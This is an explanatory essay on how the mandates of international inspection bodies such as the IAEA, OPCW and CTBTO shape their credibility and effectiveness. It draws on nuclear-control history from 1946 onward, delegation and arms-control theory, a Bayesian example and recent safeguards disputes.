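# How the mandates of international inspection bodies affect their credibility and effectiveness

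## Inspection bodies and their mandates

States use international inspection bodies to check whether governments keep their treaty promises about nuclear, chemical and other dangerous technologies. Each body has a mandate, which defines what states have authorised it to do. Governments have argued over these mandates since 1946. Some have wanted inspectors to have wide powers, because a government that cheats will hide things wherever inspectors are not allowed to go. Others, fearing bias or interference, have wanted to limit inspectors to a short list of technical tasks.

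The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the oldest and largest of the bodies, opened in Vienna in 1957 and now has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff, according to Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. Its dual mandate is to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to run safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Most safeguards agreements now stem from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

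The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements a single treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. At first its inspectors mainly watched states destroy the stockpiles they had declared. With that job largely done, they have turned to monitoring the chemical industry and investigating alleged attacks in Syria.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The organization is still provisional because its founding treaty, from 1996, has not entered into force.

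The UN Security Council created two temporary commissions, UNSCOM (the United Nations Special Commission) and later UNMOVIC (the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission), to deal with Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Both answered to the Council rather than to the members of a treaty. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors.

### Who finds, who judges, who enforces

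The three standing bodies share one basic design, which the former Australian diplomat Findlay (2020) describes in detail in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*. A secretariat of international civil servants monitors states and reports the facts. A governing body of member states' representatives (the 35-member Board of Governors at the IAEA, the 41-member Executive Council at the OPCW) decides whether a state has broken its obligations. Forceful enforcement is left to the Security Council, the only international body that can impose legally binding sanctions on a state. Each of its five permanent members has a veto, which no state has in the governing bodies.

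Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to all members and to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Diplomats call the report to the Security Council a referral. The Agency's own penalties are modest. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

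Newspapers often write that "the IAEA" has found a country in breach, which blurs the difference between the secretariat's report and the Board's vote. Secretariat staff take an oath of impartiality, and the Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government, but the Board's members are governments. Findlay compares the Board's non-compliance hearings to an impeachment, in which the language is judicial but the proceedings are political. India, for example, which has never joined the NPT, had long been lenient towards Iran but began voting against it in 2005 while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States. A vote cast in those circumstances is weak evidence of what Iran had done, whatever the merits of the staff report.

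The Security Council sometimes returns a hard case to the secretariat and demands more verification. Its members may disagree on what to do or want time for diplomacy. In either case, the inspectors are left with a problem that inspection alone cannot solve.

### The five dimensions of a mandate

An inspection body's mandate can be broad or narrow in five respects that matter. It can be broad in one and narrow in another, so calling it broad or narrow means little without saying in which respect.

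A mandate's subject is what the inspection body may check and in which states. The OPCW covers chemical weapons in states that have joined its convention, so it did not independently seek to verify allegations of chemical attacks in Syria until Syria joined in 2013.

Access concerns the places and people that inspectors may reach. The IAEA Statute grants inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but ties that access to materials, equipment and facilities that the Statute requires to be under safeguards. The right of entry therefore does not cover a workshop outside the safeguards arrangement.

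A mandate may limit the information staff can use to their own measurements and the state's declarations, or it may also allow satellite images, published sources and foreign intelligence. Findlay notes that the IAEA secretariat learned from its experience in Iraq that it could no longer ignore open sources, and later felt obliged to examine material from Israel about Iran's past nuclear work.

An inspection body's mandate determines which judgements it may state in its own name. A body may have the power to establish that a chemical attack happened but not the power of attribution, which means naming who carried it out. In June 2018, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its secretariat the power of attribution for Syria in a controversial decision.

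An inspection body's mandate determines what consequences it can initiate for a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the OPCW can only recommend that its members take "collective measures" against a violator.

No single label fits the CTBTO well. Its sensors cover the whole planet, including the territory of states that never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and its officials have publicly criticised tests by such states. But nobody can issue a legally binding judgement under the treaty until it enters into force.

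### Credibility and effectiveness

An inspection body is credible to the extent that outside observers and states, including states that dislike its findings, believe its reports. It is effective if it detects or deters violations, or gives well-founded assurance that there are none. Credibility and effectiveness often occur together, but a body can have either one without the other.

Suppose inspectors may visit only the plants a government has declared. They do the work meticulously, their figures are right and no one disputes them. Meanwhile the same government enriches uranium in a building it never listed. The reports are credible, and as assurance about the country they are close to worthless. If outsiders read them as a clean bill of health, the result is a false clearance, a clean report on a violator. (The opposite error is a false alarm, an adverse report on a state that complied.)

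If inspectors find a hidden building after a tip from a rival state's intelligence service, their finding may be correct and still not be widely believed. The accused government can call the evidence a forgery, and if its allies agree, the governing body may split.

Credibility and effectiveness affect each other. Deterrence depends on would-be violators expecting an adverse report to persuade people, so a body that few believe will probably deter less, even if its laboratories are good. The Security Council's response to a sound report is a separate matter, but future violators will take note of that too.

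### From ownership to consent, 1946 to 1957

The first plan for international nuclear control went far beyond inspection. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the US State Department asked five consultants to help prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recounts that the consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection provide security but ended by unanimously rejecting it as the main safeguard.

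They reasoned from the technical fact that producing nuclear energy for power and producing it for bombs are, for much of their course, the same activity. If a treaty banned bombs but let nations run the plants, only good faith would keep the plants from being used to make bombs. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. They would also have to know the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search for a type of factory whose design principle they did not know. An agency that only inspected would fall behind in that knowledge.

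Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human difficulties of inspection. They cited an estimate that one uranium diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. These foreigners would question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. The consultants doubted that able people would take on such dreary police work, and thought Americans would find the prying as obnoxious as anyone else would. Suspicion would also reinforce itself, since a nation that feared a neighbour's secret programme would have a reason to start its own.

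*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Uranium is indispensable for making nuclear explosives or power on any scale, so the authority would start by owning or leasing the world's useful supplies of uranium and thorium. It would also run the dangerous plants and leave the safer activities to nations, which would reduce inspection to a manageable size. This much broader mandate would also make violations simple to judge. Since only the authority could lawfully operate a dangerous plant, any government that operated one would be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for.

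Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed a version of this to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he added "condign punishments" for offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the authority, and insisted that no veto should protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

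Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and require their destruction within three months, with controls to follow. In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. In his fullest statement, made on 14 February 1947 and printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he said the American plan aimed at a monopoly for one country, put off the ban indefinitely, and gave an international authority the right to possess and manage plants. He also said it broke the UN Charter, under which sanctions need the agreement of all five permanent members, and that dropping that rule meant assuming from the outset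 that the great powers would be the violators. In March he added that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to a press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

The two sides were closer on how inspections should be conducted than this suggests. The UN commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority decisions within the inspection body but insisted on keeping the veto over punishment. In June 1947 Moscow proposed a system of reporting and inspection for national nuclear programmes. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, the Agency's official history, likens it to the system that states accepted under the NPT twenty years later, except that it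 would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate, roughly as the consultants had judged inspection without ownership.

The Baruch Plan's failure does not prove that states will not accept a broad mandate, because a more modest American offer might have failed as well. Stalin had launched his own bomb project in August 1945, and Fischer thinks he would never have accepted such a transfer of power. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable.

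In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would hold a bank of nuclear material for peaceful use. He recommended the idea because it could start without a dispute over worldwide inspection. The plan for a bank failed, but the agency was created as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in a form that depended on states' consent. A state that joined took on only one legal obligation, which was to pay its share of the budget. Under its Statute, the IAEA would apply safeguards to projects it assisted, and to other activities if the states concerned asked for them, with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

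Some states objected even to this. Fischer recounts that India wanted to put off discussing safeguards and settle them case by case, and opposed applying them to natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own CIRUS reactor. France also objected to safeguards on uranium, because it resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union sought a smaller budget and fewer responsibilities for the Agency. It also backed India and other developing countries against safeguards, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. When 82 states met in New York in September 1956 to settle the text, several developing countries likened the safeguards to neo-colonialism. One clause that angered them would let the Agency require states to deposit plutonium with it.

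American officials had the opposite worry. Some doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible, and so questioned whether the United States should help to build reactors abroad. They went ahead partly because they expected other suppliers to care less about diversion. They and their allies defeated most attempts to weaken the safeguards, but India won a phrase limiting the Agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". The Soviet Union won a duty to report security questions to the Security Council, where enforcement would be subject to the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

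The historian Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that states adopted the instruments they could agree on and passed over the most foolproof ones. Their agreement does not show whether the instruments they adopted were good enough.

### Two questions and very few cases

Two questions have recurred in these disputes ever since. The first is whether the scope of a mandate, on any of its five dimensions, affects a body's credibility and effectiveness. The second is whether smaller states accept supranational rule-setting only when the rule-maker's powers are limited. Supranational rule-setting means making rules that bind states, or that are too important for them to ignore, without each state's separate consent.

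The founding years do not settle the question about smaller states. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands all voted in 1946 for the sweeping authority Baruch proposed, and the resistance came from a great power. Ten years later, developing countries protested against a far milder proposal. But the 1946 votes only endorsed a report and did not oblige any state to hand over a mine or a plant, whereas India in 1956 was concerned about a particular reactor.

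Later experience provides more evidence, but still not much. There have been only three standing bodies and a few temporary ones, a universe of cases that Findlay calls tiny. The bodies differ in technology, membership and age as well as in mandate, so a better record at one of them may have nothing to do with its powers. States also fit the mandate to the case. The Security Council gave the first Iraq commission its powers over a country that had just lost a war, so some of what the inspectors achieved there must be due to the defeat.

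The success of inspections is also hard to measure. A government that decides not to cheat because it fears inspectors leaves little evidence of that decision, and an undetected violator looks the same in the records as a state that complied. Outsiders can properly test an inspection report only where captured files, a confession or later access has shown what was there, and this has happened in few countries.

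## Theory: why states limit inspectors and when a report is believed

Because there are so few inspection bodies to study, scholars have borrowed from more general work on why governments delegate tasks. They disagree about whether the main danger is that an organisation escapes its members' control or that its strongest members have too much control over it.

### Handing over a task

In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply principal-agent theory, which comes from economics and the study of domestic politics. A principal gives an agent limited authority to act on its behalf and can revoke it. For an inspection body, the principals are the member states and the agent is the secretariat. The agent may put in too little effort or shift policy towards its own preferences, and governments also spend money and attention supervising it. Governments weigh these losses against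 the benefits of delegating. Hawkins and colleagues expect them to delegate less when their preferences diverge or when an organisation's voting rules do not match the real distribution of power.

This theory fits inspection bodies poorly, because the members of a treaty both employ the inspectors and are inspected by them. A government that plans to cheat, or that merely has embarrassing secrets, may want the inspectors to do their job badly, and it can vote for a small budget and a short list of sites. The theory fits the Iraq commissions better, since the Security Council wrote their mandates and Iraq was the country inspected.

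Hawkins and colleagues also separate discretion from autonomy. Principals grant discretion deliberately, by setting a goal and letting the agent choose the steps. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principals' controls are in place. The UN inspectors in Iraq, for example, had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Tierney (2008) describes repeated American attempts to shape the conduct and language of UNMOVIC and the IAEA. A secretariat with broad formal powers may therefore be less free than one with narrow powers that nobody pressures. Treaty texts mostly show discretion, so researchers have had to look for autonomy elsewhere, including in statistical studies of many organisations.

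### What independence is for

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the key properties of such bodies. Independence matters to inspection because Moscow would learn no more from a report that Washington could dictate than from the American ambassador. Member states have to give up some control to get a report that their rivals will believe. Tight supervision keeps the staff from pursuing their own aims, but it also makes their findings less useful.

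Independence also carries the risk that an organisation will stray from its purpose. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore find that many international organisations do not do what their creators intended. Drawing on Max Weber's analysis of bureaucracy, they argue that the features that make these organisations powerful also make them prone to dysfunction. In an inspectorate, written procedures help staff treat friendly and hostile states alike, but staff may come to judge their work by the number of procedures they complete, or may see every unanswered question as grounds for more powers.

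*Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes an episode at the IAEA that critics could read in this way. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large hidden programme in Iraq, the Agency's specialists put more effort into finding clandestine activities and less into routine visits to declared plants. They introduced the changes under a succession of labels, including "information-driven safeguards" and the "State-Level Concept", and many member states lost track. In September 2012 the members asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain how the changes fitted together. Russia wanted the members to approve the plans formally.

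A delegation theorist would see this as an agent rewriting its own contract. Hibbs thought the specialists had sound reasons, since some states had shown that they would risk cheating and the members would not pay for more inspections. Both judgements may be right, because the staff could have made safeguards more effective while losing some of the trust their reports depend on.

### Inspectors may see too much

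The American consultants of 1946 expected people to resent inspectors as prying foreigners. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments have a strategic reason to keep inspectors out, because someone who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

Their model has two states. One may secretly invest in arms, and the other monitors it and can respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Because arming and conflict waste resources, both could gain from a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second rewards it with better terms. The first state will not cheat in secret as long as

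δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, and so the most that cheating can put at risk. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment that follows a broken deal. k is the cost of the effort, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, whether through detection or when the finished weapon appears, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

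This condition sets a minimum for monitoring, which must be good enough to deter cheating. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much of military use that it would gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would never need perfect monitoring.

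Inspectors need more access when weapons are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, but states will accept less of it where the sites hold other secrets. A ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium is easier to police than a ban on building them into bombs, because production takes a few large plants, while assembly could happen at any of many military bases. Civilian uses add a further difficulty, since states want to restrain the military side of a technology without losing its civilian benefits (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*).

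Coe and Vaynman test the argument on negotiations from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspection, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspection, which Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

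In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American officials devised a narrower scheme. It gave inspectors access to one production plant and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

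The British evidence is persuasive because officials wrote it for one another, whereas a government that says in public that it must protect its secrets may be hiding a violation. The statistic that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over two centuries does not show how much of that arming the trade-off caused. In a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also open the way to arms control.

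An international body could in principle remove the problem by letting its inspectors go wherever they needed to and revealing only whether the state had complied. For this to work, according to Coe and Vaynman, the monitoring side must trust the inspectors to report cheating, and the inspected side must trust that its adversary has not penetrated the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. A state may thus accept broad access more readily if the mandate limits what inspectors may pass on.

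### Intelligence from member states

Governments also pass information to inspectors. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* starts from a choice that intelligence services often face between exposing another government's violation and protecting their source. If they expose the violation, a spy may be arrested, or other governments may learn what satellites can see and move their work underground. In 1978, according to the book, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they kept quiet.

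Publishing the conclusion without the evidence seldom convinces outsiders, because they cannot check the claim and the accuser usually has an interest in the result. Sharing the evidence only with close allies may not help either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it may also need votes on the IAEA's Board of Governors from countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

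An organisation that can keep secrets can solve this problem. Its staff receive the material in confidence, test it against other sources and publish only their conclusions. If they have inspection powers, they can use a tip to choose a site and then report their own findings. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some process for protecting sensitive information. Their data covered 106 organisations, according to Ethics & International Affairs (2021).

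A government will share information whenever it expects the gain to exceed the harm, so secrecy need not be perfect. One official admitted to Carnegie and Carson that members assumed a few states could spy on some of his organisation's systems, though the systems still kept everyone else out. Their interviews also suggested that smaller bodies with narrow functions leak less than large bureaucracies. This is an argument for limiting a mandate to a narrow subject while letting staff use a wide range of information.

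The nuclear evidence comes from data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA that Carnegie and Carson collected for *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They found that when the Agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the theory, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reform alone. According to Carnegie and Carson, the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible, and it also changed which states wanted nuclear weapons and who would protect them.

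Whether governments share intelligence with inspectors depends on their interests as well as on whether the inspectors can store it safely. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report on rivals but not on friends. They also think states are unlikely to let an international body run its own spies, partly because they fear being spied on themselves. The inspectors therefore rely on a small group of countries with large intelligence services, which can decide when to provide intelligence and when to withhold it.

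States outside that group have objected. Hibbs reports that Moscow protested when Amano suggested in 2011, partly on the basis of members' intelligence, that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. By the end of 2012, Russian diplomats had been criticising the Agency's approach as "intelligence-driven" for several years. Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western countries wanted to use such safeguards to enter the national security domain of developing countries. Both governments had their own reasons to object, but Hibbs, who supported the Agency's changes, also warned that poor handling of outside information would seriously compromise the Agency's credibility. Suppliers often degrade photographs before sharing them, to hide what their cameras can do, which makes the images harder to authenticate. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence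 creates risks for both inspectors and intelligence services, but still considers it critical to effective verification.

Carnegie and Carson reply that a reputation for judging evidence fairly is different from a reputation for receiving a balanced supply of it. They are right, and an agency can protect its reputation for fair judgment by publicly rejecting bad intelligence. But if the supply is uneven, even an agency that weighs every tip honestly will look hardest at the rivals of the states that supply its intelligence, so its clean report on a friend of those states is weaker evidence.

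Publishing a well-founded accusation can also do harm. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity about violations may weaken a rule, because it shows how often states break it and makes the violators look more threatening to their neighbours. A government that accepts this argument could favour limiting inspectors' authority to make public judgements, even if it trusts them completely.

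### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can separate the effect of access from the effect of doubts about bias. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real agency. Suppose observers put the chance that a state is violating its treaty at 10 per cent (p). Inspectors cover a share c of the places where a violation could be, and detect 90 per cent of the violations in those places (d). They wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f. After an adverse report, the chance of a violation is

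pcd / [pcd + (1 − p)f]

and after a clean report it is

p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 such states are violators, inspectors with narrow access (30 per cent coverage, 2 per cent false alarms) catch 27 violators and wrongly accuse 18 of the 900 compliant states, so 27 of their 45 accusations are right. They also issue 955 clean reports, 73 of them on violators. The table gives the results for this case and for two versions of broad access.

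| Access | Coverage | False alarms | Violation still likely after a clean report | Violation likely after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30% | 2% | 7.6% | 60% |
| Broad | 80% | 2% | 3.1% | 80% |
| Broad, with real or suspected bias | 80% | 10% | 3.3% | 44% |

A clean report from the narrow body gives little reassurance, lowering the suspicion only from 10 to 7.6 per cent. Broad access makes clean reports much more reassuring, and bias towards accusation hardly changes that. But such bias makes accusations much less credible, because compliant states far outnumber violators and even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong accusations than right ones. Suspected bias is enough to weaken an accusation. An observer who believes that the inspectors accuse one compliant state in ten should give their adverse report a 44 per cent chance of being right, while a neighbour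 who trusts them gives the same report an 80 per cent chance.

In this example, the broad body's accusations become less convincing than the narrow body's once observers believe its false-alarm rate is above about 5.3 per cent. Broad access could raise the rate close to that level even if the inspectors are unbiased. If each place searched adds a small, separate risk of a false alarm, widening coverage from 30 to 80 per cent raises the overall rate from 2 to about 5.2 per cent. An accusation is then right about 60 per cent of the time, as it was under narrow access, but a clean report is still far more informative than it was under narrow access.

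Observers may also suspect inspectors of favouring the accused. If they think the broad body ignores or suppresses half of what it would otherwise report, a violation remains 6.8 per cent likely after a clean report, almost as likely as under narrow access. Doubts about impartiality weaken accusations more than clean reports only when observers suspect the inspectors of hostility to the accused. Prior beliefs also matter. An ally that initially thinks a violation only 1 per cent likely should put the likelihood at 27 per cent after an adverse report from the trusted broad body, and so may honestly remain unconvinced.

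The calculation also assumes that violators do not choose their sites to avoid inspection. If they do, a clean report from the narrow body is even weaker evidence of compliance than the table suggests.

### Predictions the cases can test

If broad access matters most, bodies that have it should miss fewer violations that later come to light, and states should rely more on their clean reports. If inspectors instead keep their credibility by staying with a few technical tasks, governments friendly to an accused state should accept measurements and samples but begin to dispute the work when inspectors name culprits or use foreign intelligence. Both views can be true in the Bayesian example, where accusations become less believable but clean reports do not.

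The theories also differ over why states obstruct inspectors. If states do it to hide violations, obstruction should be most common at sites where captured records later show there were banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman would also expect it at palaces, security offices and military bases that contained nothing illegal.

Delegation theory predicts that inspectors will get their widest powers from a small group of states that agree with one another and do not expect to be inspected themselves. It also predicts that members will restrain a secretariat that exceeds its mandate, whereas Barnett and Finnemore's account suggests that the staff will often prevail. Carnegie and Carson expect better protection of secret intelligence to lead to more discoveries, mostly about rivals of the states that supply it. If the critics are right about dependence, the suppliers' allies should accept those discoveries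 and the allies of the accused should reject them, whatever the quality of the evidence.

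## Comparing the written powers of the inspection bodies

Comparing narrow and broad mandates requires a way to judge how broad each one is. The treaty texts are the natural starting point because governments argued over their clauses before signing them. The table compares the three standing bodies on the five dimensions and adds the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

| Dimension | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO | Biological Weapons Convention |
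|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear material in states with safeguards agreements | Chemical weapons and chemical industry in member states | Nuclear explosions anywhere | Biological weapons, with no body to check |
| Access | Agreed points in declared plants; more places under the Additional Protocol; special inspections | Declared sites; challenge inspections at a member's request | Remote sensors; on-site inspections only after the treaty enters into force | None |
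| Information | State reports, own measurements, satellite images, open sources, members' intelligence | State declarations, inspections, laboratory analysis | Data from its own sensors | No inspectors to gather evidence |
| Judgements | Staff report facts; Board decides on non-compliance | Staff report facts and, for Syria, name attackers; Council decides on non-compliance | Staff publish detections; no binding judgement before entry into force | No inspectors' findings |
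| Consequences | Loss of assistance or membership rights; report to the Security Council | Loss of rights; recommended "collective measures"; Security Council | None binding before entry into force | Security Council only |

IAEA staff can use the widest range of information and have the most freedom to act on it. According to Findlay, the Agency's Director General can build a case against a state and take it to the Board, whereas at the OPCW and under the test-ban treaty only a member state can formally bring a case. The biological weapons treaty has only a three-person support unit.

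The IAEA is also unusual in letting states vote on compliance with a treaty they never joined. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but can sit on the IAEA Board, which votes on whether other states are complying with it. At the OPCW, every member is bound by the convention it helps to enforce.

### What a safeguards agreement allows

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the model in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. This assures states that inspectors will not use their visits to study other things. Read strictly,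 it also prevents inspectors from examining work on a bomb's electronics or conventional explosives if no nuclear material is involved.

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant and look at its records. They may spend at most one sixth of an inspector's working year on each reactor. The state can object to individual inspectors, and it can withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. For each accounting area in a plant, the Agency's technical conclusion is a figure for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded stock and the stock actually present, with its margin of error. This figure cannot reveal a building that the state never declared, because there are no records for it.

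The Board's powers under the same agreement are much broader. It can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. It does not need proof that the state has diverted anything, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. A government that shuts inspectors out may therefore face a referral even if the Agency detects no diversion.

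### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if the material listed in it is where the state claims, in the stated amounts. It is complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring and counting at declared plants, but to check completeness they have to look for anything the state has not declared.

Governments have disagreed over whether INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to look for undeclared nuclear material. The agreement gives the Agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, which must include material the state has hidden. But its detailed procedures are mostly about declared plants. Findlay thinks undeclared material was always part of the mandate and faults the Agency for neglecting it until the Iraqi case. The IAEA General Conference has since endorsed the wider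 reading, noting in a 2024 resolution that the agreements should provide for verification of "correctness and completeness". This clarifies the Agency's duty more than its means of carrying it out, because inspectors who can enter only the strategic points have limited ability to verify completeness.

The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 prompted the Agency to separate the reforms it could make at once from those that needed new legal authority. It put the latter into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), which each state is free to sign or refuse. According to the American non-profit NTI (2021), a state with a protocol must report, and accept checks on, its nuclear fuel cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, which makes it harder to delay a visit through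 paperwork. Inspectors also gain short-notice access to places outside the declared nuclear sites.

By June 2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). All but six also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, whose protocols differ considerably from the model. Guinea and Somalia have since brought protocols into force, raising the total to 146.

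Even when a state has a protocol, the Agency conducts a long evaluation before drawing what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had a broader conclusion, while 63 others with both agreements were still waiting for one. For a state without this conclusion, the Agency can at best vouch for the declared material. That wording protects the Agency's credibility, provided readers notice that it covers only what the state has declared.

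The Additional Protocol's wide adoption is some evidence that smaller states will accept broad access when each can decide for itself. Andorra and Palau have protocols, as do countries with large nuclear industries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. But the number of adopters overstates how much states have given up. In June 2025, 86 states had an up-to-date small quantities protocol, which relieves countries with little or no nuclear material of most inspections. For many of them, an Additional Protocol requires little more than paperwork. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) includes states that have signed without ratifying, but it does not list Argentina, Brazil, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

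*IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a November 2026 Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, describes the inspection text that accompanies Saudi Arabia's planned nuclear deal with the United States. Inspectors already at a covered site could enter any part of it at as little as two hours' notice, but they would have no such right anywhere else. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the outcome "very satisfactory", but agreed that an Additional Protocol gives more access. His praise is weak evidence that the terms are adequate, because he was then running for UN Secretary-General, a post he could not get if the United States opposed him.

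### The dispute over the state-level concept

In 2012, members asked Director General Amano to explain the state-level concept, a way of planning inspections for a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Staff first list the plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, including those through secret plants. They then estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those that use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Finally, they choose the inspection measures in the state's agreement that would meet those goals.

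Under the IAEA's state-level concept, two countries with identical reactors may receive different numbers of visits, depending on the staff's judgement. Amano's explanation of the concept, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*, went to the Board in September 2013 and made the dispute worse. Rockwood, a former head of safeguards law at the Agency, described the reaction as "decidedly vitriolic" in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She was most worried that some members went beyond criticising the concept and challenged the Agency's authority to verify that a state had no undeclared material.

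Members also asked which states the method would cover and whether the Agency could vet all the data it needed. They wondered if its long investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia, already critical of the use of intelligence, questioned whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective. In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), Russia's representative in Vienna called it a "false impression" that implementation belonged to the secretariat alone. He argued that the members could set the core parameters of implementation, and that they had more reason to do so once staff were tailoring safeguards to each state.

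The secretariat replied in IAEA (2014) that the concept applied to all states and stayed within the existing legal framework and the scope of each state's agreement. It already had 53 tailored approaches in place, all for states under "integrated safeguards", the combined regime for states with a broader conclusion. The Board took note of the document, which let the work continue without endorsing it.

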